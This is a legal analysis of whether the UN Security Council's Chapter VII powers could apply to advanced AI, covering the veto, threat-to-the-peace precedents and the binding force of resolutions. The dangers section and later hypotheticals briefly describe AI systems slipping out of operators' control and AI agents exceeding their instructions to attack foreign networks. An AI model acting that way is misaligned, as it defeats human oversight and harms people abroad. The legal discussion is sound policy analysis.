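# The UN Security Council's Chapter VII powers and advanced AI

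## What can the Security Council do under Chapter VII?

UN members have given the Security Council, a body of fifteen states, the main responsibility for international peace and security. Its strongest powers come from Chapter VII of the UN Charter (Articles 39 to 51), which lets it impose sanctions and authorise armed force. Under Article 25, every UN member agreed in advance to carry out the Council's decisions, so a state can be legally bound by a decision it argued against or had no vote on. Reuters' *Austria, Portugal, Trinidad and Tobago and Zimbabwe elected to UN Security Council* (2026) describes the Council as the only UN body able to make legally binding decisions of this sort. The International Court of Justice's judgments are also binding, but only on the states that are parties to the case.

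It is an open question whether these powers could reach advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems and the projects that build them. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, the Council has debated AI repeatedly, most recently in an informal dialogue on 2 September 2026, but nobody has properly worked out how AI relates to the legal trigger for Chapter VII. No Council resolution on AI is known as of late 2026. The analysis of Chapter VII and AI below is therefore inferred from the Charter and the Council's record on other dangers, chiefly weapons and terrorism.

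### Seats, votes and the veto

Five states hold permanent seats on the Security Council: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, which includes all 193 UN members, elects the other ten members for two-year terms, five each year. The United Nations' *Five countries elected to serve on UN Security Council* lists the elected members for 2026 as Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia, whose terms end that December, and Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Latvia and Liberia, whose terms end in December 2027. Austria, Kyrgyzstan, Portugal, Trinidad and Tobago, and Zimbabwe take over the five vacated seats on 1 January 2027 (United Nations, *General Assembly*, 2026).

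Article 27 gives each member one vote. Procedural decisions need nine votes from any members. All other decisions need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". This phrase is the only legal basis for the veto, and the word "veto" does not appear in the Charter.

In practice, a permanent member can block a text only by voting "no", although the phrase read literally would require all five to vote yes. Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019), a guide from an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, explains that an abstention, or even an absence, counts as concurrence. The United Nations' *Voting System* describes abstention as the course for a permanent member that does not fully agree with a draft but does not wish to block it. In 2020, resolution 2504 passed even though four of the five abstained, according to The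 Procedure of the UN Security Council, a website that updates a standard reference book on the subject.

Even when all five permanent members agree, they still need the votes of four elected members to reach the required nine, and any seven members can block a draft by not voting for it.

Adding an item to the agenda and inviting someone to brief the Council are procedural decisions, which cannot be vetoed. A single permanent member therefore cannot keep AI off the agenda, though it can stop any measure that comes out of the discussion. It may not need to cast a vote to do so, because sponsors often drop a draft when they expect a veto. Diplomats call this a "hidden" or "pocket" veto, and official statistics do not capture it. Security Council Report's *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists only four open vetoes in 2025.

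The Charter's one exception to the veto is that a party to a dispute, even a permanent member, must abstain from Council decisions on it under Chapter VI, which deals with the peaceful settlement of disputes. Chapter VII has no such rule. The Charter doesn't explain the difference, but the likely reason is that Chapter VI mostly produces recommendations, so a great power risks little by abstaining, while a Chapter VII decision could cut off its trade or send troops against it. As Security Council Report recounts, the big powers made the veto a condition for founding the UN, so that the Council could not act on peace and security without at least their acquiescence. A duty to abstain from enforcement votes would have let the Council act against one of them without that acquiescence.

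Even under Chapter VI, the duty to abstain has almost no practical effect. The last member to abstain on this ground did so in 1960. In March 2014, Russia vetoed a draft resolution that would have denied validity to the Crimean referendum. The draft fell within Chapter VI, yet no member at the meeting claimed that Russia had to abstain (Sievers and Daws, 2017, *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)*). Ukraine complained later that year that the rule was being neglected, and Poland was still raising the issue in June 2026 (United Nations, *General Assembly Urges Deeper Analysis of Inaction in Security Council Annual Report*).

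If the Council voted on Chapter VII measures against an AI project in the United States or China, the host state could lawfully veto them.

### Articles 39 to 42

To act under Chapter VII, the Council first determines under Article 39 whether a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression" exists. If it finds one, it either makes recommendations or decides on measures. In resolution 83 of June 1950, for example, it found that North Korea's attack on South Korea was a breach of the peace.

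The Council has the same tools available under each of the three labels, so the choice among them has limited legal effect. By 2019, it had found an act of aggression only four times. A measure on AI would most plausibly be based on a "threat to the peace", because a breach must already have happened, whereas a threat need not have caused any harm yet. "Threat to the peace" is also the most flexible label. Security Council Report traces how the Council extended it from wars between states to internal conflicts, terrorism, pandemics and the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and calls the determination a political decision.

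Under Article 40, before the Council recommends or decides anything further, it may call on the parties to take provisional measures to keep the situation from getting worse. These measures do not affect anyone's rights or claims. Resolution 83, for example, called for an immediate end to the fighting and for North Korean forces to withdraw to the 38th parallel. An AI equivalent might be a call to suspend the training of a particular system while investigators establish the facts.

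Article 41 covers measures short of armed force. Under the 1945 text, these "may include" interrupting economic relations, transport, post, telegraph, radio and "other means of communication", and breaking off diplomatic relations, so the list is not exhaustive. The Council has cited Article 41 in its sanctions on North Korea and Iran. An embargo on the chips that AI developers need would fit easily under "economic relations", and "other means of communication" could arguably cover remote access to a data centre.

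Article 42 allows action by air, sea or land forces, including a blockade. The Council does not have to try sanctions first if it considers that they "would be inadequate". The founders expected states to make troops available to the Council through special agreements under Article 43, but in practice the Council authorises willing states to act. In resolution 2793 of September 2025, it authorised UN members to turn an existing security mission in Haiti into a "Gang Suppression Force", initially for twelve months. China, Pakistan and Russia abstained. The Council need not name the article it is using, so lawyers often have to infer whether a given use of force rests on Article 42.

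Article 2(7) of the United Nations Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, but makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. A government might object that the rules for its own AI companies are a domestic matter, but the exception would still apply. Even under Chapter VII, Article 24 requires the Council to act in accordance with the purposes and principles of the UN.

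### What the Council produces, and who follows it up

The Council expresses itself mainly in three kinds of text. The figures for 2025 come from Security Council Report.

| Text | Agreement needed | Standing | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Nine votes and no veto | Formal decision that can bind states | 44 |
| Presidential statement | All fifteen members | Formal decision, normally without binding force | 8 |
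| Press statement | All fifteen members | Not a decision | 34 |

(The United Nations counts 35 press statements for the same year.) Statements are weaker than resolutions but need wider agreement, because members negotiate the wording until nobody objects instead of voting. It can therefore be easier for a divided Council to pass a resolution with several abstentions than to issue a statement. Output of every kind has fallen. The 44 resolutions were the fewest since 1991, and only 61.4 per cent were adopted unanimously, compared with 83.9 per cent between 2014 and 2023.

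The Council has so far used only softer forms of action on technology. In October 2024 it adopted a presidential statement that committed it to considering scientific advances more systematically (Security Council Report, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A resolution would not necessarily have gone further, because resolutions can contain recommendations as well as binding paragraphs.

Article 29 allows the Council to set up subsidiary bodies, which handle most day-to-day enforcement. When the Council imposes sanctions, it usually creates a sanctions committee of all fifteen members. The committee adds names to the sanctions list, rules on exemption requests and reviews states' compliance. It normally decides by consensus, so any member, including an elected one, can hold up a listing. Rarely, the matter goes back to the Council for a vote.

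Most committees rely on a small panel of independent experts to investigate breaches, identify those responsible and recommend improvements. The committee must agree on each expert before the Secretary-General appoints them. Political disputes can cause long delays. In 2025, Council members did not agree on who would chair the subsidiary bodies until 29 May, the longest delay since records of these appointments began in 1979.

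The Counter-Terrorism Committee and the 1540 Committee, which deals with weapons of mass destruction, promote standards that apply to every state rather than to one target. The Council has also created peacekeeping missions and international criminal tribunals. The Joint Investigative Mechanism is a relevant precedent for a technical subject such as AI. The Council set it up in 2015 with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria.

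### Advanced AI and its dangers

Developers make an advanced AI system by training a very large mathematical model on text, images and other data. The trained model can write, program, analyse and carry out tasks on a computer. Training requires compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. It produces model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Chips and data centres are bulky, expensive and can be counted, while weights can cross a border over a network. UN Secretary-General António Guterres drew a similar contrast at the Security Council's first debate on AI, saying that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world and leave very little trace (UN Security Council, *Maintenance of international peace and security*, 2023). The builders are mostly private companies in the United States,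 such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and in China, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the same meeting that private firms had the computers, data and capital for this work and would probably keep shaping the technology.

The dangers that bring AI before the Council differ in who causes the harm. Terrorists or criminals might misuse a system. Clark's example was one that helps people understand biology and could also help them create biological weapons. States might use AI against each other in cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns or weapons, and the NYU Center on International Cooperation warns that responsibility for such attacks is hard to establish. A third danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' instructions and they cannot reliably stop it. The opening speakers in 2023 raised this indirectly. Guterres mentioned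 malfunctioning systems and security risks that arise by accident, and Clark spoke of chaotic or unpredictable behaviour that appears only after release. Loss of control is probably the most awkward of these dangers for the Council, which is used to dealing with an identifiable wrongdoer, because there may be no hostile party, only a company, the state it operates from, and a system that neither controls.

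### The path a measure must take

A binding measure against any of these dangers would have to get through the same five stages. A single resolution usually contains the first three, and the Council votes on it as a whole.

1. The Council finds a threat. It has to treat some AI activity, or some use of AI, as a threat to the peace under Article 39. Concern about the technology in general would be a much weaker basis than a described danger.
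2. It chooses a tool. The options run from a duty on all states to pass domestic laws, through sanctions and inspections, to force. What works against a smuggler of chips may be useless against copied weights.
3. The drafters find binding words. "Decides" normally creates a duty and "calls upon" normally does not, so much of the bargaining over a text concerns its verbs.
4. The draft wins nine votes and escapes a veto, including the veto of any permanent member whose own companies it would affect.
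5. States carry it out. Under Article 48 the action falls to all UN members or to those the Council selects. The Council has no customs service and no AI regulator of its own, so an embargo on chips would depend on officials in the exporting countries stopping the shipments.

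## Could AI development be declared a threat to the peace?

The Charter's drafters deliberately left "threat to the peace" undefined. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, Bolivia and the Philippines wanted a list of acts of aggression that would oblige the Council to respond. The committee working on this part of Chapter VII refused. It reported that advances in modern warfare made a complete list very difficult, that the Council might neglect unlisted acts, and that automatic triggers could start enforcement too early. The committee left the Council "the entire decision" on what counts as a threat, a breach or an act of aggression.

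That history helps the case for including AI, because the delegates expected weapons they could not yet describe. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) describes the Charter as technology-neutral, meaning that its main rules on peace and security depend on effects, whatever the means. The International Court of Justice took the same view in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, applying the Charter's rules to any use of force "regardless of the weapons employed". The Council would therefore need no new legal power to make an Article 39 determination on AI, but it would need to explain how a particular AI activity endangers international peace.

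### How practice widened the term

Some early findings concerned dangers inside one territory that alarmed its neighbours. In 1966, after a white minority government in Rhodesia had declared independence from Britain, the Council treated the situation there as a threat to the peace and imposed its first mandatory economic sanctions. In 1977 it found that South Africa's acquisition of arms was a threat. Findings on ethnic cleansing and genocide followed in 1993 and 1994 (Maroz, 2026, *Principles of Responsible State Behavior with Respect to Activities within the Lifecycle*).

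The broadest wording dates from 31 January 1992, when the Council met for the first time at the level of heads of state and government and issued a presidential statement (S/23500) declaring that "non-military sources of instability" in the economic, social, humanitarian and ecological fields "have become threats to peace and security". Lawyers often quote this sentence as a turning point, but less often quote the next one, which left these problems to the UN membership as a whole, "working through the appropriate bodies". The statement also called the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction a threat, but here the Council's members committed themselves to preventing the spread of technology for researching or producing such weapons. It would matter a good deal which of these two passages a future text on AI resembled.

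Later texts vary in the strength of their wording and in whether they cite Chapter VII.

| Text | Danger | Key phrase | Cites Chapter VII? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential statement S/23500 (1992) | Non-military instability | "have become threats to peace and security" | No |
| Resolution 1308 (2000) | HIV/AIDS | "may pose a risk to stability and security" | No |
| Resolution 1373 (2001) | Terrorism | "like any act of international terrorism, constitute a threat to international peace and security" | Yes |
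| Resolution 1540 (2004) | Proliferation of weapons of mass destruction | "constitutes a threat to international peace and security" | Yes |
| Resolution 2177 (2014) | "unprecedented extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa" | "constitutes a threat to international peace and security" | No |
| Resolution 2532 (2020) | COVID-19 | "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security" | No |

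*Applying Chapters VI and VII of the Charter of the United Nations* (de Souza Dias, 2021), a study of how those chapters apply to cyber operations, lists HIV, Ebola and drug trafficking among the threats to the peace that the Council has recognised. The Council's wording supports this for Ebola but hardly for HIV, which it described only as a possible risk.

Ebola is the most useful precedent for a danger that no enemy caused. By September 2014 the disease had killed more than 2,000 people in West Africa. In the preamble of resolution 2177, the Council expressly determined that the outbreak was a threat to international peace and security, because unless contained it might lead to civil unrest and a worse security climate in countries recovering from war. The Council then urged and called on states to act, for instance by lifting general travel restrictions, but imposed no sanctions. The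 resolution is therefore a much better precedent for finding that AI development threatens the peace than for ordering states to do something about it.

COVID-19 had killed about half a million people by July 2020, far more than Ebola, but the Council described it in weaker terms, using the Chapter VI phrase "likely to endanger." The United States and China had spent months arguing over whether the text should mention the World Health Organization. The label evidently depends on what members can agree on as well as on the size of the harm.

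The Security Council has also become slower to recognise new threats. Maroz names Ebola, foreign terrorist fighters and the potential for non-state actors to acquire chemical weapons among those added from 2014 to 2017, but finds no new threat between 2018 and 2023.

### The limits, and who enforces them

The Council's duty under Article 24(2) to respect the UN's purposes and principles does little to constrain an Article 39 determination, because the first purpose in the Charter includes "the prevention and removal of threats to the peace". Peremptory norms set a firmer limit. These are the few rules of international law that no treaty can set aside, such as the bans on genocide, slavery and torture. In 2022 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, concluded that a binding act of an international organisation creates no obligation to the extent that it conflicts with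 such a norm. This limit applies mainly to the measures the Council chooses, and an order to stop training an AI system would be very unlikely to breach it.

The best-known judicial discussion comes from the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb whom the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) tried for atrocities in Bosnia. Tadić argued that the Council had no power to create the tribunal. The Appeals Chamber rejected this argument on 2 October 1995 but, according to the ICTY's summary, held that it could assess whether the Council had acted lawfully when it needed to establish its own authority.

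In paragraphs 28 to 32 of the decision, the judges accepted that the Council "exercises a very wide discretion" under Article 39, but denied that it is *legibus solutus*, or unbound by law, because a treaty created the UN and the Council cannot have wider powers than the organisation it belongs to. A determination must stay at least within the purposes and principles of the Charter. After making one, the Council has a wide choice of measures. Human Rights Watch's *Jurisdiction*, a digest of the tribunal's case law, records the holding that creating the tribunal fell squarely within Article 41, although that article does not mention courts.

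The judges did not have to apply the limit they described, because the war in the former Yugoslavia met the test on any reading and Tadić had stopped disputing the point. The passage is therefore good authority that some limit exists, but it gives little guidance on where that limit lies.

No court reviews the Council's findings as a matter of course. The International Court of Justice said in 1971 that it "does not possess powers of judicial review or appeal" over the decisions of UN organs. Libya came closest to changing this after the United States and the United Kingdom demanded that it hand over two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya sued both states in March 1992, relying on a treaty that it said allowed it to try the men itself. While the Court was considering Libya's request for interim protection, the Council adopted resolution 748, which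 found that Libya's failure to renounce terrorism was a threat to the peace and imposed sanctions. The Court refused the request because the duty to obey the resolution appeared to override the treaty. In 1998 the Court decided that it had jurisdiction, so it could still have ruled on the resolution's validity, but the parties ended the cases in 2003 before it did.

In the Bosnian genocide case of 1993, Bosnia objected to a Council embargo that kept its government from obtaining weapons. Judge Elihu Lauterpacht reasoned in a separate opinion that a resolution could not bind states if it made them accessories to genocide. But he also made clear that the Court could not substitute its judgment for the Council's on whether a threat to the peace exists.

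Some lawyers conclude that a threat is whatever the Council decides to call one. Judge Weeramantry, although he dissented in Libya's favour in 1992, thought only the Council could judge whether the conditions for Chapter VII existed. Security Council Report also views finding a threat as a political decision. According to an opinion article in The National (2026), Article 39 then works less as a legal standard than as a "voting outcome", which is a much less stable basis.

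Others hold that a finding must be based on facts and have a real link to international peace. De Souza Dias accepts that the Council has wide discretion but reads its practice as requiring at least an indirect link to armed conflict, violence or material harm. The history of resolution 1422 supports this view. In 2002, under pressure from the United States, the Council used Chapter VII to shield peacekeepers from prosecution by the International Criminal Court if their home states had not joined it. Canada and other governments objected that no threat to the peace existed. The Council renewed the measure once, and in 2004 the United States stopped seeking another renewal.

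The Council's drafting mostly fits the stricter view, since the Council tends to explain how a danger could lead to conflict. If it omitted this explanation for AI, a court would be unlikely to stop it. States can provide a more practical check by refusing to comply. In 1998 African governments resolved to stop observing the flight ban on Libya unless the United States and the United Kingdom accepted a trial in a third country. Within months, the two countries had proposed one in the Netherlands. Governments could likewise refuse to carry out measures based on an AI finding that most of them thought baseless.

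### Can a risk count before the harm occurs?

The Council has acted on dangers at an early stage. It adopted resolution 1540 when no terrorist group had a nuclear weapon. In 2006 it imposed sanctions on Iran through resolution 1737 over the "proliferation risks" of a nuclear programme that had produced no bomb. The resolution cited Article 41 but did not expressly find a threat to the peace.

Maroz distinguishes more sharply between a threat and a risk. The Charter uses "threat" and never "risk". In her account, the two differ in probability, and only a threat can lead to sanctions or force. De Souza Dias also writes that a threat implies imminence. On that reading, a danger that experts place some years away would not qualify. The Iranian case suggests a less strict requirement, since the Council sanctioned a programme for what it might lead to.

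A harder problem with the nuclear and chemical precedents is that those weapons had already killed people in large numbers, so nobody disputed what they could do. The uncertainty was about who would get them. With loss of control over AI, experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and what form it would take. The Council could borrow a test from the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion on climate change, in which, as Maroz notes, the Court assesses a risk of significant harm by both its probability and its severity. A small chance of an enormous harm could then count for as much as a likely but limited one. However, the Court was discussing environmental duties, and the Council has never adopted this test for Article 39.

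Waiting for proof is also risky. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, recalls a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easy to control early on, when nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it, but by the time the harms are clear, control has become difficult and expensive. Similarly, Security Council Report notes that Council members may see a technology's security effects only after developers have deployed it widely. This is a good reason to investigate early, though it does not show that any given system is dangerous. Article 34 of the Charter allows the Council to investigate a situation that might lead to international friction without first finding a threat to the peace.

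### Applying the law to AI

The NYU Center on International Cooperation lists the "underdeveloped" link between AI and Article 39 among five gaps in the Council's handling of AI. It argues that the Council's design suits identifiable actors, attributable conduct and threats that members can recognise, while AI involves private companies and systems whose workings outsiders can barely observe. It recommends that the Council clarify the link through its existing bodies and agenda items, because the permanent members would not agree to create new ones.

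Legal scholarship has only begun to fill this gap. Maroz lists many AI-enabled threats to the peace, from cyberattacks on infrastructure to deepfakes that falsify history. Some closely match earlier Council findings, but others, such as falsified history, are far from anything the Council has called a threat. She also confirms that the Council has not yet classed any harmful effect of AI as a threat to the peace.

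The easiest case is a terrorist group that uses an AI system to make a pathogen. Resolution 1373 covers the terrorism and resolution 1540 the biological weapon, so the Council would be adding a new method to two dangers it already recognises. At the Council's 2023 debate, Guterres warned that AI could make it easier for terrorists to cause mass harm, the Deccan Herald reported. A sceptic could rightly point out that the group and its pathogen are the threat, and that the AI system is a tool like a laboratory or a textbook. The Council could still name the plot as the threat and direct measures at whatever made it possible. In earlier resolutions on terrorism, it similarly drew attention to the role of information technology in spurring violence. Both schools of lawyers could accept a finding of this kind.

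Suppose instead that AI agents, meaning systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, attack networks in other countries. The Council is not known to have found a threat to the peace based on a cyberattack alone, so the precedents are indirect. De Souza Dias considers ransomware and attacks through widely used software good candidates for such a finding. She points to the NotPetya attack of 2017, which hit Ukraine's main airport and state banks and shut down automatic radiation sensors at Chernobyl. She is less sure about attacks that damage only data, with no prospect of physical harm. The AI-orchestrated espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 would probably be a weaker case if it only stole information. Maroz sets an even higher bar for attacks on infrastructure, requiring effects comparable to those of an armed attack. That standard resembles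 the test for self-defence, and the Council has never required so much to find a threat to the peace.

Governments may also be unable to establish who was responsible, and if the agents went beyond their instructions, there may be no culprit in the usual sense. Article 39 does not require one, as the Ebola finding shows. The Council could also focus on how the host government responded. In 1992 it determined that Libya's failure to act was a threat to the peace, and in 1999 it determined the same about the Taliban's refusal to hand over Osama bin Laden. By analogy, the Council could find a threat to the peace if a government knew that agents were attacking hospitals abroad from its data centres and declined to shut them down.

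The Council's response to North Korea's nuclear test in 2006 is a fairly close precedent for acting against a state's military AI programme. The Council found "a clear threat to international peace and security" and ordered the country to suspend its ballistic missile programme as well. This helps to answer the main objection, that states may lawfully arm themselves and no general treaty bans military AI, because no general treaty bans ballistic missiles either. In 1977, many governments made arms purchases like South Africa's, but the Council based its finding against South Africa on its government's policies and acts. For that reason, the precedents would support a finding against a state that joined military AI to aggression or to an illicit nuclear programme, but they would not cover an ordinary programme resembling those of a dozen other states. Maroz includes an "AI arms race" among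 her threats, but the Council's record offers little support for this, since it was the General Assembly that described the nuclear arms race as a danger to peace.

The case of a company training a system that its own staff call uncontrollable is much less settled. Ebola is a precedent for a danger without a hostile party, and Iran for a programme that had not yet produced the feared result. The UN's advisory work on AI has also described extreme scenarios involving systems that nobody can control or contain. The weak point is evidence. Staff may be wrong or disagree among themselves, and the company will probably deny the claim. When the Council acted on Iran, it had years of reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors had visited the sites. The General Assembly has created a scientific panel on AI, as the Stimson Center notes, but the panel assesses research and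 is a poor substitute for inspectors with access to a company's systems.

Warnings from staff would still be a strong reason to investigate. De Souza Dias explains that the Council can investigate only specific situations under Article 34, and a named training run at a named company would be specific enough. If the host government then refused any outside check, the Council could treat the refusal as part of the threat, as it did with Libya. A finding based only on employees' statements would satisfy lawyers who think the Council's judgment is purely political. Other lawyers would want more, probably evidence that the system could cause harm across borders and that nobody could stop it.

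It would be hardest to argue that advanced AI development in general is a threat to the peace. The nearest precedents are the Council's findings on all international terrorism and all proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, which did not single out a country or an incident. But hardly any government claims a right to commit terrorism or to give nuclear weapons to private groups, whereas many are promoting AI. According to the United Nations record of the Council's 2023 debate, Guterres pointed to AI's potential in medical research and climate monitoring. A position paper on cyber issues held by the Cyber Policy Portal argues more generally that new technologies "do not pose a threat per se" and that only their dangerous use could challenge international peace. Russia has gone further and questioned how AI as an overall theme relates to the Council's mandate at all. Even the Council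 members most interested in AI have been careful. In a joint statement in December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece promised to "remain seized of the implications of AI", but the Stimson Center observes that they took no position on how to govern it.

AI's civilian benefits would not by themselves prevent the Council from finding a threat to the peace. Nuclear technology produces electricity and treats cancer, yet the Council has found threats in its spread to particular actors and in particular nuclear programmes. But this precedent supports a finding about specific AI activities, not about AI development as a whole. A draft resolution based on it would have to name the dangerous activity, such as training a system that its operators cannot reliably shut down, or giving a terrorist group the weights of a model capable of designing pathogens.

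## Which Council decisions bind states, and do they bind companies?

Article 25 obliges UN members to accept the Council's decisions and to carry them out "in accordance with the present Charter". Governments have argued over what counts as a decision, and the Charter does not list the words that mark one. They have also argued over the phrase "in accordance with the present Charter", which some lawyers think limits binding decisions to those made under Chapter VII.

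Article 48 lets the Council choose which members must act, so a decision on AI could apply only to the few states that make advanced chips or host the largest data centres. Those states would have to carry it out directly and through the international agencies they belong to. Article 49 would require them to help each other do so.

### The Namibia opinion

The leading authority on what counts as a binding decision concerns Namibia, which South Africa governed as South West Africa under a mandate from the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. In 1966 the General Assembly ended the mandate because South Africa had not met its obligations, but it could not make South Africa leave, so it turned to the Security Council. In 1969 the Council called on South Africa to withdraw, and then to do so before 4 October of that year. When South Africa stayed, the Council declared its presence illegal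 in resolution 276 of January 1970 and called upon all states to refrain from any dealings with it that were inconsistent with that finding. None of these resolutions cited Chapter VII. The Council then asked the International Court of Justice what the legal consequences were for states.

In its advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice (1971) found no support in the Charter for the argument that Article 25 applies only to enforcement measures under Chapter VII (paragraph 113). Article 25 refers to the Council's decisions without restriction. It is outside Chapter VII, straight after Article 24, in the part of the Charter on the Council's general functions and powers. Articles 48 and 49 already make enforcement decisions binding, so Article 25 would be superfluous if it covered only those decisions.

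The Court also considered an argument that the resolutions merely exhorted states to act. It answered in paragraph 114 that the wording of a resolution needs careful analysis, and that whether the Council has used its power to bind depends on:

- the terms of the resolution
- the discussions that led to it
- the Charter provisions it invokes
- all other circumstances that might help to determine its legal consequences.

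The Court itself applied this test briefly. It pointed to the preamble of one of the 1969 resolutions, which recalled members' duties under Article 25, and concluded that the main paragraphs of resolution 276 bound every UN member. Those paragraphs used the verbs "declares" and "calls upon".

The Court found by 13 votes to 2 that South Africa had to leave Namibia. It found by 11 votes to 4 that other UN members had to recognise that South Africa's presence there was illegal and avoid dealings that implied otherwise. They could not make treaties with South Africa about Namibia, send diplomatic missions that covered the territory, or do business that might entrench South Africa's authority there. By analogy, if the Council declared a particular AI project illegal, other states might have a duty not to assist it even without an embargo. The analogy is imperfect, because South Africa had lost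 its legal title to Namibia, whereas no general rule of international law forbids training an AI system.

### Does a binding decision need Chapter VII?

Advisory opinions are not binding, and the judges were divided on this one, *Namibia (S.W. Africa)*. In a dissent, the British judge Gerald Fitzmaurice (1971) argued that the Council can bind states only under Chapter VII, or possibly in some cases under Chapter VIII, which deals with regional organisations. He relied on Article 24(2), which lists the chapters that set out the Council's specific powers. He reasoned that if the relevant chapter allows only a recommendation, Article 25 cannot turn it into an order, because otherwise that article's words "in accordance with the present Charter" would add nothing.

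The Court and Fitzmaurice each accused the other of making part of the Charter superfluous. The Court's argument is stronger, because its reading still gives the disputed words a use, which is to exclude decisions that go beyond the Council's powers. But Fitzmaurice observed that the drafters of the Namibia resolutions seemed to have carefully avoided clear language about peacekeeping powers. His point is fair, because a government that votes for a deliberately vague text may not expect a court to find a legal duty in it.

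Some governments still take a view close to his, as a 2024 dispute over Gaza showed. After a series of vetoes by the United States, China and Russia, the Council's ten elected members proposed resolution 2728, which demanded an immediate ceasefire for Ramadan and the unconditional release of all hostages. It passed on 25 March by 14 votes to none, with the United States abstaining, according to the United States Institute of Peace. The State Department's spokesman and the US ambassador to the UN called it "non-binding", the blog Informed Comment (2024) reported. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that Council resolutions are binding.

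According to Maya Ungar of the International Crisis Group, quoted in Peace News' *The UN security council ceasefire resolution is binding on Israel*, the United States follows a narrower legal tradition in which a resolution does not bind if it neither uses the word "decides" nor invokes Chapter VII. South Korea, an elected member, made the same two points. The Palestinian human rights group Al-Haq calls this view a minority position. Other elected members told a press conference that all Council resolutions are binding, the newspaper Dawn reported.

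The Namibia test supports neither general rule. It does not require Chapter VII, and it would be pointless if every resolution were binding. Applied to resolution 2728, the test gives a mixed result:

- **Terms.** These favour a duty. Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers, told Jacobin that no "magic words" are necessary and that "demands" is mandatory language.
- **Discussions.** Members disagreed openly about the effect of the text they had just adopted.
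- **Charter provisions.** The lack of any reference to Chapter VII counts against a duty, though not decisively.
- **Circumstances.** The Council had spent months trying to respond to a war, which makes it less likely that members meant only to offer advice. On the other hand, the United States may have let the text through because it considered it non-binding.

On balance, the case for a binding duty is stronger. It made little difference in Gaza, where the fighting continued through Ramadan.

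### How much the verb matters

Drafters can avoid most of this argument by writing "decides" and citing Chapter VII. In resolution 731 of January 1992, the Council "urges" Libya to respond fully to requests from the United States, the United Kingdom and France over the Lockerbie bombing. Ten weeks later, acting under Chapter VII in resolution 748, it "decides" that Libya "must now comply". The requests were the same, but only the second resolution clearly made compliance a legal duty. The example also weakens an argument in Dawn that the Council could not have "decided" a ceasefire in Gaza. Since the Council can decide that a party must do something, it could have decided that the parties must stop fighting.

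"Demands" is usually enough to create a duty, especially in a Chapter VII resolution. "Calls upon" is the hardest to classify. Drafters often use it for recommendations, but the Court found it binding in the Namibia case, and Article 41 lets the Council "call upon" members to apply sanctions. A court would need very strong evidence from the rest of the test to read "urges" as an order.

### When Council duties conflict with treaties

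Under Article 103, if a member's obligations under the Charter conflict with its obligations under any other international agreement, the Charter obligations prevail. This rule covers binding Council decisions because the Charter requires members to carry them out.

The best-known application is the International Court of Justice's order of 14 April 1992 in *Questions of Interpretation and Application of the 1971 Montreal Convention*, Libya's case against the United Kingdom. The Court put resolution 748 ahead of the aviation security treaty on which Libya relied, by 11 votes to 5. It reached the same result, by the same vote, in Libya's case against the United States. Both orders were provisional, and the judges accepted only "prima facie", or on first appearance, that the resolution was binding. The legal scholar Thomas Franck thought the majority had quietly reviewed the Council's action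 and upheld it.

No known case applies Article 103 to AI, but its likely effect on trade and investment treaties is fairly clear. Many investment treaties let a foreign company claim compensation from a government that seizes its property or treats it unfairly. If the Council ordered states to shut down a certain type of AI project and a foreign owner of a data centre brought such a claim, the government could answer that its duty to the Council overrode its promise to investors. A government that stopped chip exports on the Council's orders could answer a trade complaint in a similar way. It might not even need Article 103, because Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade makes an exception for action that states take under their Charter obligations on peace and security.

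This defence protects a government only as far as the Council's order goes, so a government that confiscated a data centre when the Council had ordered only a suspension would still be liable for the difference. A recommendation would not help, because it creates no obligation that could override the treaty. Arbitrators might also find that shutting a project down does not conflict with paying its owner, in which case the government would have to do both.

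Article 103 does not mention private contracts or licences. The Council dealt with this in resolution 748 by calling on states to act regardless of any contract, licence or permit that predated the sanctions. An AI resolution would need a similar paragraph, since companies commonly rent compute under long contracts and exporters may already hold licences to export chips.

### Who has to obey

Articles 25, 48, 49 and 103 refer to members of the UN, which are states. States outside the UN have no duty under Article 25, although the International Court of Justice held in the Namibia case that they too should act in accordance with the decisions on South Africa. This matters for AI because most of the world's advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, which has no UN seat. China's government maintains that its membership covers Taiwan, but Beijing does not run the island's customs. Taiwan has chosen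 to follow UN sanctions on North Korea, so it might cooperate on AI as well.

The Council sometimes addresses armed groups and political leaders directly. The main guidance on whether this binds them is the International Court of Justice's *Unilateral Declaration of Independence (Advisory Opinion)* (2010). In 1999 the Council placed Kosovo under UN administration through resolution 1244. In 2008 Kosovo's leaders declared independence from Serbia, and the General Assembly asked the Court whether the declaration was lawful. The Court had to consider, among other things, whether the resolution had forbidden those leaders to declare independence.

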